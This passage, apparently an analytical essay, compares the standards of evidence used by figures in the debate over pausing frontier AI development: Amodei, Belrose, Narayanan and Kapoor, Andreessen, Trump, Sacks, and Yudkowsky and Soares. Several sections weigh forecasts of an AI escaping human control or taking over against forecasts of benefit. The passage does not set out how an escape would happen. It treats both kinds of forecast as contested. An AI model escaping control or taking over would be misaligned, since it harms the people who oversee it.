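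Amodei also fears that authoritarian states will build advanced AI first, but he still counts the catastrophe as a possible outcome. He wants democratic countries to slow down together without losing their lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect American models from theft while seeking an agreement with Beijing. The size of the lead therefore limits how long democratic countries can safely slow down on their own.

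Belrose argues that the institutions needed to enforce a worldwide pause would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny, which she counts as an existential risk. Maximin is hard to apply when one option risks extinction and the other risks permanent tyranny. People would have to decide which is worse, and if they thought the two were about equally bad, they would need to know which was more likely.

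### One standard or two?

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so forecasts that it will cure cancer and forecasts that it will kill everyone both describe a system that doesn't exist. A writer may still require stronger evidence for one forecast if she can explain why wrongly accepting it would be worse. The 2023 signatories did this by requiring more confidence when the effects are larger, and Narayanan and Kapoor did it by placing the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. It is harder to defend treating the same kind of evidence as worthless when it points to danger but sufficient when it points to benefits.

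Andreessen comes close to doing this. He complains that people who fear extinction offer no testable hypothesis and can't say what would prove them wrong, but he offers no comparable test for his own confident prediction that AI will improve almost every part of life. He could answer that existing AI already helps students and doctors. But if evidence from existing systems counts, the attack on Hugging Face counts too.

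Trump treats the benefits as certain and the danger as imaginary. It is odd to think that AI will be powerful enough to decide which country dominates the world but certain never to escape human control. His administration has been more cautious than he sounds. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar. In AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026), Trump boasts of stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and stopping something because it is potentially bad is a precaution.

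David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, is more consistent about the evidence. He told Altman and Amodei that he couldn't see what they saw in their laboratories, and that he would support them if their unreleased models frightened them enough to slow down. But he thinks they should do it on their own. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, likewise implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. Neither answer addresses the problem, described in "Pacing the Frontier", that a company that slows down alone may fall behind less careful ones.

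Belrose asks advocates of a pause to show clearly that its benefits would significantly outweigh its costs, because governments don't pause most new technologies. She also forecasts global tyranny, which is as unprecedented as an AI takeover, and her forecast is at least as speculative as many takeover forecasts. Her better argument is that engineers learn to make systems safe by building and testing them, so a pause may stop the research it is meant to allow, as the recombinant DNA moratorium did. This objection is weaker if researchers can keep studying the most advanced existing models, which is what Amodei wants to do with the extra time.

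Narayanan and Kapoor expect both the benefits and the dangers of AI to arrive slowly, because people and institutions take decades to adapt to a new technology. This weakens the case against a short pause, since a one-year delay in new models would sacrifice little if firms need many years to make good use of existing AI. The pause would also achieve little if they are right, but it could prevent a disaster if Amodei is right, so someone unsure which view is correct has some reason to accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger objection to long bans, which they think would concentrate AI in fewer hands and make society less resilient.

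Some supporters of a pause also apply an unequal standard of proof. The 2023 signatories wanted developers to prove that AI was safe, but they didn't require comparable proof that a pause would be safe. They cited human cloning and changes to the human germline (genes that people pass on to their children) as examples of technologies that society had paused. Many countries still ban both, so they are poor precedents for a six-month pause and support Barnett's warning that a pause can become permanent.

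Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody understands how modern AI works, yet they are nearly certain about what a superintelligence would do. They reconcile these claims by arguing that we can sometimes predict a result without predicting the steps. An amateur who plays a strong chess program can't foresee its moves but can be confident of losing. This is a good argument if a superintelligence would be our opponent. Sceptics dispute that it would be, and the chess example doesn't show that they are wrong, because somebody designed the program to win.

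Their near certainty also affects how they judge the dangers of a ban. They think governments should be ready to destroy an illegal data centre, even at some risk of war. A small chance of nuclear war may be worth accepting if the risk of extinction is 95%, but if it is 1%, enforcing the ban could be more dangerous than the AI.

Amodei is confident about the benefits and about his ability to control the risk, which he believes the right choices can make "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The claim is a prediction about systems far more capable than any that developers have tested, and it deserves as much scrutiny as a prediction of doom. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That doesn't tell us what the company would do if it thought the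 chance of failure was 5%.
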